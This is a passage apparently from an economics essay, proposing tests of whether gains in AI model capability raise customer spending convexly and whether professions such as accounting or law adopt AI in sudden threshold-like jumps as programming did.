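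A cleaner test would follow the same customers and the same kind of work through several model releases. It would use the prices they actually paid, since large customers get discounts, and exclude periods when the seller was short of compute. The relationship would be convex if each five-point gain on the index raised spending by more dollars than the last, with the number of users held fixed.

Other professions will provide another test. If accounting or law follows the path of programming, with slow growth, a year of very fast growth and then a slowdown, thresholds describe single markets well. If several professions have their year of very fast growth at the same time, even economy-wide figures should show it. A steady rise in each profession, with people still reading most of the AI's output, would favour the gradual view.
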